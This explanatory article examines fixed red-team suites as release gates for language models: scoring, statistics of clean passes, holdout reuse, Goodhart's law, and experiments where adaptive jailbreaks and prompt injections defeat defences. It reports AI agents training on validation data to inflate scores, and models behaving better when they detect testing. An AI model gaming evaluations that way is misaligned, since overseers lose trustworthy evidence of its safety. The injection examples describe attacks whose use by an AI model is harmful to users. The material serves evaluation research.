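# Fixed red-team suites as release gates, and how models learn to pass them

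## What a fixed adversarial suite is and how it comes to decide a release

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The name comes from American war games in which a "blue team" fought a simulated enemy, the "red team". Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it for attempts to make a model produce something it should not. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a systematic effort to make a model act in unintended ways that break its developer's goals or policy. Policies differ because a tutor for children, for example, needs different rules about violence from a writing aid for novelists.

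An adversarial suite is a stored set of prompts or scenarios meant to make a model misbehave, together with a rule for scoring the responses. Much testing uses such suites, though red teamers can also look for failures by talking to the model. A suite becomes a release gate when a model must reach a set score on it before being deployed.

Stored suites are easy to rerun, and they test every version of a model with the same questions. They also make up most published safety testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for risks and triggers chosen in advance, while 33 search for new variants of risks already understood. When developers use a model's failures on a suite to guide training, a later pass may mean that the model has become safer, or only that training has fitted it to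 those questions.

### One test item, from prompt to score

A hypothetical library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and must never reveal who committed the murder. One item in the library's suite is a prompt in which a reader claims to have finished a novel and asks for the murderer's name. The item also includes a scoring rule that fails any response that reveals the murderer.

A tester sends the prompt. The chatbot declines, then adds that the reader might think again about the man who prunes the roses. The person, model or other program that decides whether this reply is a failure is called the judge. A program that only searches the reply for the murderer's name would record a safe response, while a librarian who knows the book would recognize the hint and record a failure.

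*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which is the ruling an expert would give on whether a response breaks the policy. Testers rarely have that ruling for every response, so they use a judge that approximates it, often badly, and the judge's errors directly affect the score.

For each such prompt, J = 1 if the judge records a failure and J = 0 if it does not. The attack success rate over n prompts is (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour, so a lower rate is safer. If the judge records 14 failures in a suite of 200 prompts, the attack success rate is 14/200, or 7 percent, and the pass rate is 93 percent.

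That 7 percent may not be comparable with anyone else's figure. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a stated range of harmful requests, a stated criterion and stated conditions. They say two rates should be compared only if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind and each rate measures its own probability accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The library would make the same mistake if it gave one chatbot a single try at each prompt and failed another chatbot whenever any of ten tries went wrong, even if the prompts were identical.

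All 200 prompts are fixed attacks, written in advance and unchanged by the chatbot's replies. A stubborn reader who is refused will try something else. An attack revised in response to the system's replies is called an adaptive attack. *CART* (2026) presents a testing system in which each test helps to choose the next. In every model where the two methods were compared, this system found more failures and a higher average risk than replaying a fixed set of starting prompts. The difference was greatest for agents, AI systems that act through software tools, where the harm may lie in an action rather than in the final answer. These results don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, but they suggest that a low failure rate on fixed attacks underestimates what a determined attacker would achieve.

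### How a suite becomes a gate

Software engineers have long turned each bug they find into a regression test, a small test that reproduces the bug and that they rerun on every new version in case the bug returns. AI developers have adopted this practice for red teaming. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) divides the work into two stages. During exploration, people or automated attackers look for anything that breaks the rules. During consolidation, the team sorts the successful attacks and turns some of them into reproducible tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the regression suite a release gate by requiring every new deployment to pass the whole suite before release.

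Red teaming was not designed to support a release decision this way. After a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explained that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. Its results also reflect particular conditions, which may change with the model, its safeguards or the people attacking it. Yet CSET observes that when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people often hear a promise that the model will be safe. A release gate makes that interpretation part of the release decision. A failure is solid evidence of a weakness, but the value of a pass depends on how many questions the suite contained and whether the developer had already worked on them.

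In the library's case the work goes like this:

1. The new version of the chatbot fails. The gate allows an attack success rate of 2 percent and the chatbot scores 7, so the library holds it back and the developer reads the 14 bad transcripts.
2. The developer repairs it. One way is further training on requests like those 14, paired with good answers. Another is a filter, a separate program that blocks suspicious prompts or replies. Training alters the model itself; a filter leaves the model as it was and alters the product around it.
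3. The library reruns the same 200 prompts.
4. One prompt still succeeds. The rate is now 0.5 percent, the chatbot passes, and the library releases it.

The developer used testing properly, to find and fix faults, but the rerun scores the chatbot on the same prompts that guided the fixes. In ordinary software, correcting a faulty line of code usually fixes the result for every input that passes through that line, but a language model has no such line to correct. Training on 14 transcripts may teach the chatbot to keep endings secret in general, or it may teach little beyond those 14 and similar ones.

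Wang and colleagues give some reason to worry that a repair will be too narrow. They write that the harder single-message attacks look like separate, ad hoc faults that developers can patch quickly, while models hardened against single messages remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. A repair can also be too broad. A chatbot that refuses to discuss detective novels would pass the library's gate with a perfect score, so a sensible gate also includes harmless questions that the model has to answer.

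Many teams hope to avoid the problem by adding to the suite as they go. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) follows a company's internal marketing-analytics assistant while its question bank grew from 59 scenarios to 133. The task success rate stayed above the acceptance threshold, but keeping it there became harder. The paper takes this as evidence against overfitting, arguing that scenarios engineered to pass would have produced steady or rising scores. That inference is weak, because an assistant closely fitted to the first 59 scenarios and struggling with the later ones would produce the same pattern. Separate scores for old and new scenarios would have shown whether this had happened.

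### Four readings of a rising pass rate

Over the repair, the library's pass rate rose from 93 percent to 99.5. The number alone is compatible with several states of the world.

The chatbot may really have improved. The library can check by asking the people who wrote the first 200 prompts to write 200 more by the same procedure, so that the only difference is that they are new. These are matched fresh items, and a chatbot that has learned discretion should pass about 99.5 percent of them too.

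Suppose the chatbot passes only 94 percent. The 5.5-point drop is a tuning gap, the amount by which a model does worse on new tests of the same kind and difficulty than on the tests its developers used. Most of the apparent progress was then specific to the old prompts. The chatbot has still improved slightly, and a real gain and a tuning gap often occur together.

A suite is saturated when nearly all models in the field score close to the maximum. If every library chatbot on the market now scores above 99 percent, for example, the suite can no longer be used to distinguish careful chatbots from careless ones. OpenAI has retired one of its older suites that had become saturated. The cause may be field-wide improvement, field-wide tuning, or questions that were too easy to begin with, and the scores do not show which.

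The last possibility is attack drift, in which readers change what they send. It can happen without any change in the chatbot or tuning by anyone. A year on, many readers photograph a page from late in a book and ask the chatbot to explain it. The suite was written when the chatbot took only text, so it contains no such requests. Fresh items made by the old procedure will not reveal the drift, because they reproduce the old kind of attack. The library has to look at what readers are now sending.

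### China's test-bank rules

China has written a gate of this kind into official documents. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment from providers of public generative AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the detailed tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with nearly the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The two documents set the same sizes and pass marks for three question banks.

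| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that probe for 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for each check | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, gender discrimination, breach of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the rest. The third bank covers subjects including China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot cannot pass by declining everything sensitive. The 90 percent mark allows 100 bad outputs in 1,000, but both documents define model-generated content as what the model produces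 before any further processing, and they also require other safeguards, such as screening what users type.

How binding these figures are depends on the document. In the 2025 standard, the main text requires the 90 percent mark, while the bank sizes, the samples and the two refusal marks are in an appendix headed "for reference". The rule on updating the banks is weaker than it looks in both documents. TC260's 2024 text required providers to update the main bank and the bank of questions to refuse "in a timely manner", and added that they should do so at least once a month. Under that text, provisions worded with "should" do not affect the overall conclusion of an assessment, so a provider that skipped a month could still report full compliance. The 2025 wording on monthly updates is firmer, but it is in the reference appendix, whose checks on model output do not include the age of the bank.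 Neither text states how many questions an update must replace.

The standard presents the loop of failing, repairing and rerunning as good practice. Section 5.1 lists, among the measures a provider may take, building a bank of risky test questions, using it to optimise the model and testing again. The rules for the banks do not require the questions used for optimising to differ from those used for grading. Random sampling does not help, because a provider that built the bank knows every question in it. The standard's definition of the bank used for optimising suggests a remedy. The bank consists of questions capable of making the target model produce risky output. Read literally, this excludes any question that the repaired model now handles safely, and the provider would have to replace it.

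Officials also run their own tests. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's account for the newsletter ChinaTalk, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes companies opening test accounts for the provincial cyberspace authorities before launch. Companies may then go through several rounds of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) until the regulator is satisfied. The regulator does not publish what it tests. One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) relays a *Financial Times* report of a company that did not pass its first round, never learned clearly why, and got through after "guessing and adjusting". Questions that a company has never seen are a better safeguard than a question bank it wrote itself, though every extra round gives it another hint about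 what the examiner wants.

Companies appear to prepare on a far larger scale than the written minimum. A *Wall Street Journal* article of July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported a requirement of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a later *Wall Street Journal* report of agencies that coach chatbots for the official test.

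Bit Wise counted 190 successful filings by August 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings, puts the total at 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in the last two months. As of 2024, according to Bit Wise, the government published only the successes, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had passed on its first attempt or its tenth.

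## What theory says a pass is worth, and how reuse lowers it

Suppose the library commissions 200 new prompts that no developer has seen, and the chatbot answers all of them without revealing a murderer. Let p be the chatbot's failure rate, the probability that it reveals the murderer when given such a prompt. It passes any one prompt with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of a clean pass, with no failures on n prompts, is (1 − p)ⁿ.

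A chatbot that fails 2 percent of the time has a 0.98²⁰⁰ chance, about 1.8 percent, of a clean pass on 200 prompts. At a failure rate of 1 percent the chance is 13 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 82 percent. A clean pass is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 2 percent but hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1 percent.

Real gates often allow a few failures. The library's gate allowed four in 200, or 2 percent, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 4 percent would pass it about one time in ten.

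The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean pass. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 prompts the bound is 1.5 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean pass would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1.5 percent is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what the library had reason to believe before the test.

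### How far a clean pass should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, brings that prior belief into the calculation. The model has either a worrying failure rate or an acceptable one, which Kaur usually sets at half the worrying rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean pass is its probability in the worrying case divided by its probability in the acceptable case:

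Λ = [(1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is the worrying one are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. The odds stay the same if Λ is 1 and fall if Λ is smaller, making it more likely that the model is safe.

Suppose the library thinks its chatbot is equally likely to have a failure rate of 2 percent or 1 percent. The chance of 200 clean answers is 1.8 percent at the worse rate and 13.4 percent at the better one, a ratio of 0.13. After 200 clean answers, the probability of the worse rate therefore falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. If the two possible rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio would be 0.90 and the probability would fall only to 47.5 percent.

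Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a model must pass, without a failure, to support claims of different strength.

| What a clean pass should do | Worrying rate of 1 in 100 | Worrying rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model has the worrying rate | 138 prompts | 13,862 prompts |
| Happen less than 5% of the time at the worrying rate | 299 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 46,049 |
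| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 92,097 |

Which row the developer needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the developer needs the bottom row.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Suites of that size are adequate for failures that occur once in a hundred attempts, but far too small for those that occur once in ten thousand. Even 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds for a failure rate below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence rather than bigger suites.

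The numbers assume that the acceptable failure rate is half the worrying one. Distinguishing a model that fails at the worrying rate from one that almost never fails would take about half as many prompts. Most of the gap between the columns would remain, because the number of prompts required is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

A gate that requires each version to be safer than the last needs a much larger suite than one that requires a clean pass, because comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting that drop would be 23 percent.

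Kaur finds that at a worrying rate of 1 percent, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the worse model would be expected to fail about five times. The comparison is more useful when failures are rarer. At a worrying rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean run shifts the odds by less than 3 percent, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is the worse one.

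Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, and security companies have an interest in skilled testing, which does well in this framework. However, the formulas are simple enough for readers to check by hand. The failure rates Kaur uses are assumptions, and there are few published estimates for the leading models.

### What counts as a test

The likelihood ratio depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to a test. Kaur illustrates this with made-up figures for a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much if unsafe models had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and safe models had a rate of 1 in 2,000.

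If the campaign succeeds against 90 percent of both the models with a known weakness and the acceptable ones, its failure is no evidence that a model is acceptable. If it succeeds against 90 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure of a campaign that distinguishes the two groups well. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor reason to choose a test. The tester also has to know how often the test flags a model with a known weakness and how often it flags an acceptable one. Software engineers plant such weaknesses on purpose to measure the first rate. Kaur points out that AI developers almost never report it, although they routinely build models they could use to measure it.

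It is also easy to overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each in response to the model's last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over without using what the first revealed.

Near-duplicates inflate the count in fixed suites too, and AdvBench contains many. Suppose the library's 200 prompts are 20 ideas, each worded ten ways. A chatbot that resists one wording will probably resist the others. Survey statisticians correct for this grouping with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely results agree within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Kaur treats that figure as an approximation and recommends modelling the groups directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary from group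 to group. Under that model, the chatbot that fails 2 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance of a clean pass, compared with 1.8 percent if the prompts were independent.

Several answers to the same prompt also form a group. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four failures among 328 held-out prompts. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts that produce a failure. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per answer from the card. That rate is closer to what users experience.

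### Twenty candidates and one suite

So far the library has tested one chatbot once. Now suppose a developer has 20 candidate models. Each fails 2 percent of the time, on prompts unrelated to those the others fail on, and the library will release any candidate that passes all 200 prompts.

Each candidate has a 1.8 percent chance of passing. The probability that all 20 fail is (1 − 0.0176)²⁰, or about 70 percent, so there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one passes. That candidate is no safer than the rest. A reader who saw only its result would apply the rule of three and conclude that it fails less than 1.5 percent of the time, but its true failure rate is still 2 percent.

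A larger suite can correct for this. If the library wants at most a 5 percent chance that any of the 20 candidates passes by luck, each must have at most a 0.25 percent chance of doing so. That takes 297 prompts, compared with 149 for a single candidate.

This calculation assumes that the developer chose all 20 candidates in advance. In practice the developer sees each result before building the next model, so the new model may depend on the suite, and the usual formulas no longer apply directly. The main result of adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, is that the damage from reuse depends on how much the developer learns from each run.

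The least informative result that is still useful is "pass" or "fail". *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) analyses a system that gives developers only this result. If a developer chooses each model based on earlier results, each possible history of passes and fails leads to one model. The test set must be large enough to guard against a wrong result for any of these models.

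If the library replaces its suite as soon as a candidate passes, the developer can see only a run of fails while the suite is in use. That history is known in advance, so the 20 models can be treated as fixed and 297 prompts are still enough. If the library keeps the suite after a pass and goes on reporting results, there are up to 2²⁰ (about a million) possible histories, and by the same argument the suite needs 835 prompts.

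Renggli and colleagues give figures for a stricter standard, in which measured accuracy must be within one percentage point of true accuracy with 99.99 percent reliability. Testing one model takes about 46,000 labelled examples. Testing 32 models takes 63,000 if the developer sees no results and 157,000 if the developer sees whether each model passed. Replacing the test set after each pass lowers the number back to 63,000. Their system warns users when a test set has been used too often, and the developer can then use that set for practice.

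The hidden tests run by China's provincial regulators come close to this arrangement, at least for the company that never clearly learned why it failed. On this theory, a company learns little about the test from a rejection without reasons.

### Mechanisms for safe reuse

Developers usually want a score as well as a verdict. Machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, have to provide scores. Participants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard scores them against hidden answers. People who submit often enough can fit their entries to those particular answers.

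*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes to reveal less by publishing a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so participants can't learn from small fluctuations. With a margin of five percentage points, there can be only about 20 improvements, however many entries arrive. A short record of when those improvements happened contains everything participants have learned about the hidden answers.

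The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. With k entries and n hidden answers, the error in that score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as √(k/n), so a hundredfold increase in entries can make it ten times larger. Blum and Hardt simulated a deliberate attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard soon gave badly inflated scores to random guesses, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

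Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable entries. The Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced nearly the same ranking, and the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting. They suggest that participants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a participant uses several accounts, the number of hidden answers needed to maintain the same protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a company whose teams each get separate feedback and share it.

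Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a more general tool, the reusable holdout. A holdout is data kept back from training for use in checking the result. In the library's terms, the developer would have a practice suite to study freely, while a gatekeeper kept a second suite hidden. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

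1. The developer asks for a model's failure rate, and the gatekeeper measures it on both suites.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which the gatekeeper varies slightly at random, the developer gets the practice rate. The only news is that the hidden suite roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the developer gets the hidden rate with some random noise added, and the gatekeeper deducts one from a fixed budget.
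4. When the budget runs out, the gatekeeper stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any member. Here it keeps any single hidden prompt from affecting the answers much. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true rate until the budget is gone. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden suite, as long as few of them expose overfitting. Dwork and colleagues also describe a version, SparseValidate, that gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many can be "yes".

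Their experiment shows how misleading an ordinary reused holdout can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No method can predict such labels with more than 50 percent accuracy. An analyst then built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets. It appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on each set. When the analyst could consult the holdout only through Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test the guarantee.

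Neither mechanism would help much with a suite of 200 prompts. With 20 entries, the Ladder's formula gives an error of about 25 percentage points before any constant is applied, which is useless for a gate set at 2 percent. The reusable holdout needs data in proportion to 1/τ², where τ is the error it allows, so an error of one percentage point requires 10,000 prompts multiplied by further factors. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may be much smaller, but a developer who wants the guarantee needs far more than 200 prompts.

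Safety suites also tend to report results by category, which creates a further problem. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards on which users can choose how to weight several criteria. An entry that is unremarkable overall may be the best under some weighting, so the leaderboard has new results to report for many more entries. For a fixed number of criteria, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. Once the number of criteria reaches about that logarithm, the data needed grows with the square root of the number of entries, and the Ladder loses its advantage.

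Allouah and Duchi tested this by attacking stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They counted how often an attack produced a false winner, an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5 percent of trials on average when the attacker saw only new overall records, and in 95.2 percent when the attacker saw the category scores of every entry that no earlier one had beaten in every category. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, a developer who receives a separate failure rate for each of China's 31 listed risks is getting the more detailed, category-level kind of feedback.

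### Repairing only the failed prompts

The library's developer gets much more than a score, because the developer also reads the failed transcripts, which reveal prompts in the suite. Those prompts are the secret in an adversarial suite, whereas the secret in a Kaggle competition is the correct answers. Everyone already knows that the correct answer to an adversarial prompt is almost always to decline.

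A chatbot that fails 2 percent of the time will fail about four prompts in a suite of 200. If the developer repairs its answers to those four and changes nothing else, it will score 100 percent on the rerun. It will still fail 2 percent of the time on other prompts, so it would fail about four of 200 new prompts matched to the originals.

The perfect score has no value as evidence. A repaired chatbot would pass the rerun whether its failure rate on other prompts was 2 percent or 20, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A larger suite would not help, because with 20,000 prompts the developer would repair some 400 failures and the rerun would again be perfect.

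The first run, by contrast, was a fair test. Four failures in 200 give a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 5 percent for the failure rate. The library should keep that result as its estimate of how often the chatbot failed before the repair, but it needs new prompts to measure what the repair achieved.

Training a model to fix the prompts it failed usually fixes some failures on other prompts too. If it removes half of those other failures, the true failure rate falls to 1 percent, and the chatbot has a 13 percent chance of passing all of 200 fresh prompts. If it removes nine tenths of them, the chance is 67 percent. The chatbot's pass rate on the old suite is 100 percent in both cases.

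### Why practice may be kinder than the theory

Researchers have reused some machine-learning benchmarks for years with less harm than the worst-case theory allows. Models were less accurate on rebuilt versions of two image benchmarks, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, looked for the reason by having AI agents, all running on Claude Opus, develop models for eight datasets. The agents could check a validation score as often as they liked, in some cases over several hundred rounds, and it stayed close to the score on held-out data throughout. When the agents were told only whether each model had improved on the best so far, they did as well or slightly better.

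The researchers then had another agent summarise each winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A new agent that received only this note and the training data came within 5 percent of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A note that short has room for the kind of model to train and how to train it, but not for the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples, so most of what the agents had learned must have been general.

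The result changed when Bertran and colleagues let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the held-out score. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples. The experiment changed the access and the instruction together, and several tasks also used smaller or noisier validation sets, so it does not show which change mattered most. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) suggests that the instruction may not be essential. In its experiments, leading language models searched for better programs and fitted those programs to a fixed set of test configurations without adversarial prompting.

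For release gates, the reassuring part of this evidence applies to developers who see only scores. A developer who trains on the prompts its model failed is closer to the agents that could read the validation set.

### How real training breaks the assumptions

The 30 percent figure for the 20 candidates assumes that they fail independently of one another, which successive versions of a model seldom do. If all 20 failed on exactly the same prompts, trying them all would be no better than trying one, and the chance of a lucky pass would stay at 1.8 percent. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to medical software. It was written partly by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides when a company may update an approved algorithm. The paper shows that the standard correction for repeated tests is too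 strict when versions resemble one another, and that accounting for the resemblance lets through more good updates without approving more bad ones than the set limit allows.

Similar versions carry a different risk if each one only has to match its predecessor. A gate that tolerates a loss of half a percentage point per update could let through a loss of five points over ten updates. Drug regulators call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which it occurred frequently under simple approval rules. A fixed threshold, such as the library's 2 percent, keeps the standard from slipping this way.

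The theory also assumes that the prompts are independent. Near-duplicates break that assumption and make a false pass more likely. With the 20 groups of ten wordings described above, the chance that at least one of the 20 candidates passes rises from 30 percent to about 71 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the judge is fixed and correct. If the judge misses half of all failures, a chatbot that fails 2 percent of the time appears to fail 1 percent of the time, and its chance of a clean pass rises from 1.8 percent to 13 percent. Training can make this error larger if the developer's repairs reward whatever the judge accepts, because the chatbot may learn to give hints that the judge misses. If the developer switches to a stricter judge between versions, an unchanged chatbot will appear to have become less safe.

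The assumption most likely to fail in real training is that repairs do not generalise. Training may also lower the failure rate on other prompts, or it may weaken some behaviour that the suite never tests. Experiments are needed to measure how far repairs generalise, because the arithmetic is consistent with any answer.

Every formula here treats the suite as a random sample of the attacks that matter. As Kaur notes, a clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the suite. If most real attacks are of another kind, their success rate could still be high.

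### Goodhart's law

The gap between passing a suite and being safe is an example of Goodhart's law, familiar in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once authorities try to use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

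David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, all of which can affect a release gate. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing the highest score when scores are partly luck, as with the winner among the 20 candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to correct, since a statistician who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the winner's score accordingly.

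Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the measure was a good guide. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more spoiler requests may well be more careful, but this doesn't hold for a chatbot that refuses everything.

In causal Goodhart, optimisation raises a measure while bypassing whatever normally links it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers are long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, a high pass rate normally results from discretion, but repairing the four failed prompts raises the pass rate without improving the model's discretion.

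Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent games the measure. The agent could be a developer who deliberately trains on the suite, or a model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The 2022 paper excluded this form because its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

Mathematicians have also asked when optimising a flawed measure is merely wasteful and when it does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. The outcome depends on how often G and ξ take extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the possible outcomes. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high score still usually means a good result, so optimising the measure remains useful. As large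 errors become more common, the highest scores become less reliable evidence of a good result. If large errors are common enough, pushing the score higher makes the true result worse.

These results do not carry over directly to a pass rate, because the proofs rely on extreme values and a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Sampling luck on 200 prompts can make a chatbot look a few points better than it is, and choosing the luckiest candidate wastes effort but does not make the chatbot worse. Trying to pass does harm only if the error in the score grows with the effort, as it would if each round of repairs raised the score on the old prompts while weakening the chatbot's behaviour on others.

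## Experiments that set fixed suites against new or reworded attacks

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly taken systems with near-perfect scores on a fixed suite and tested them against new attacks. The systems usually do much worse. This would happen if repairs taught a model to handle only the prompts it had failed, but it would also happen if the new attacks were stronger than the old ones, so the drop alone does not establish the cause.

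Most of the experiments use either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce forbidden content. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. For example, if the library's chatbot could read reviews and send emails, someone could post a review containing instructions to email out the borrowing records.

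Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. AgentDojo, a popular suite, puts an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat. After each run, a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, so no person or model has to judge how harmful a reply was.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, which are measures added to a model to help it resist attack. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

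The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested each defence on its own benchmark where possible, usually AgentDojo for injections and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, for jailbreaks. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, revised it based on the results and did not tightly limit computing power. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring program.

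Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that work by adding instructions, attack success rates were as low as 1 percent with AgentDojo's stored attacks and above 95 percent with adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2 percent with stored attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. The filter PIGuard did better than most, with adaptive attacks succeeding 71 percent of the time.

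The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants defeated all 40 challenges. On a subset of these, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favors the humans, because only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed.

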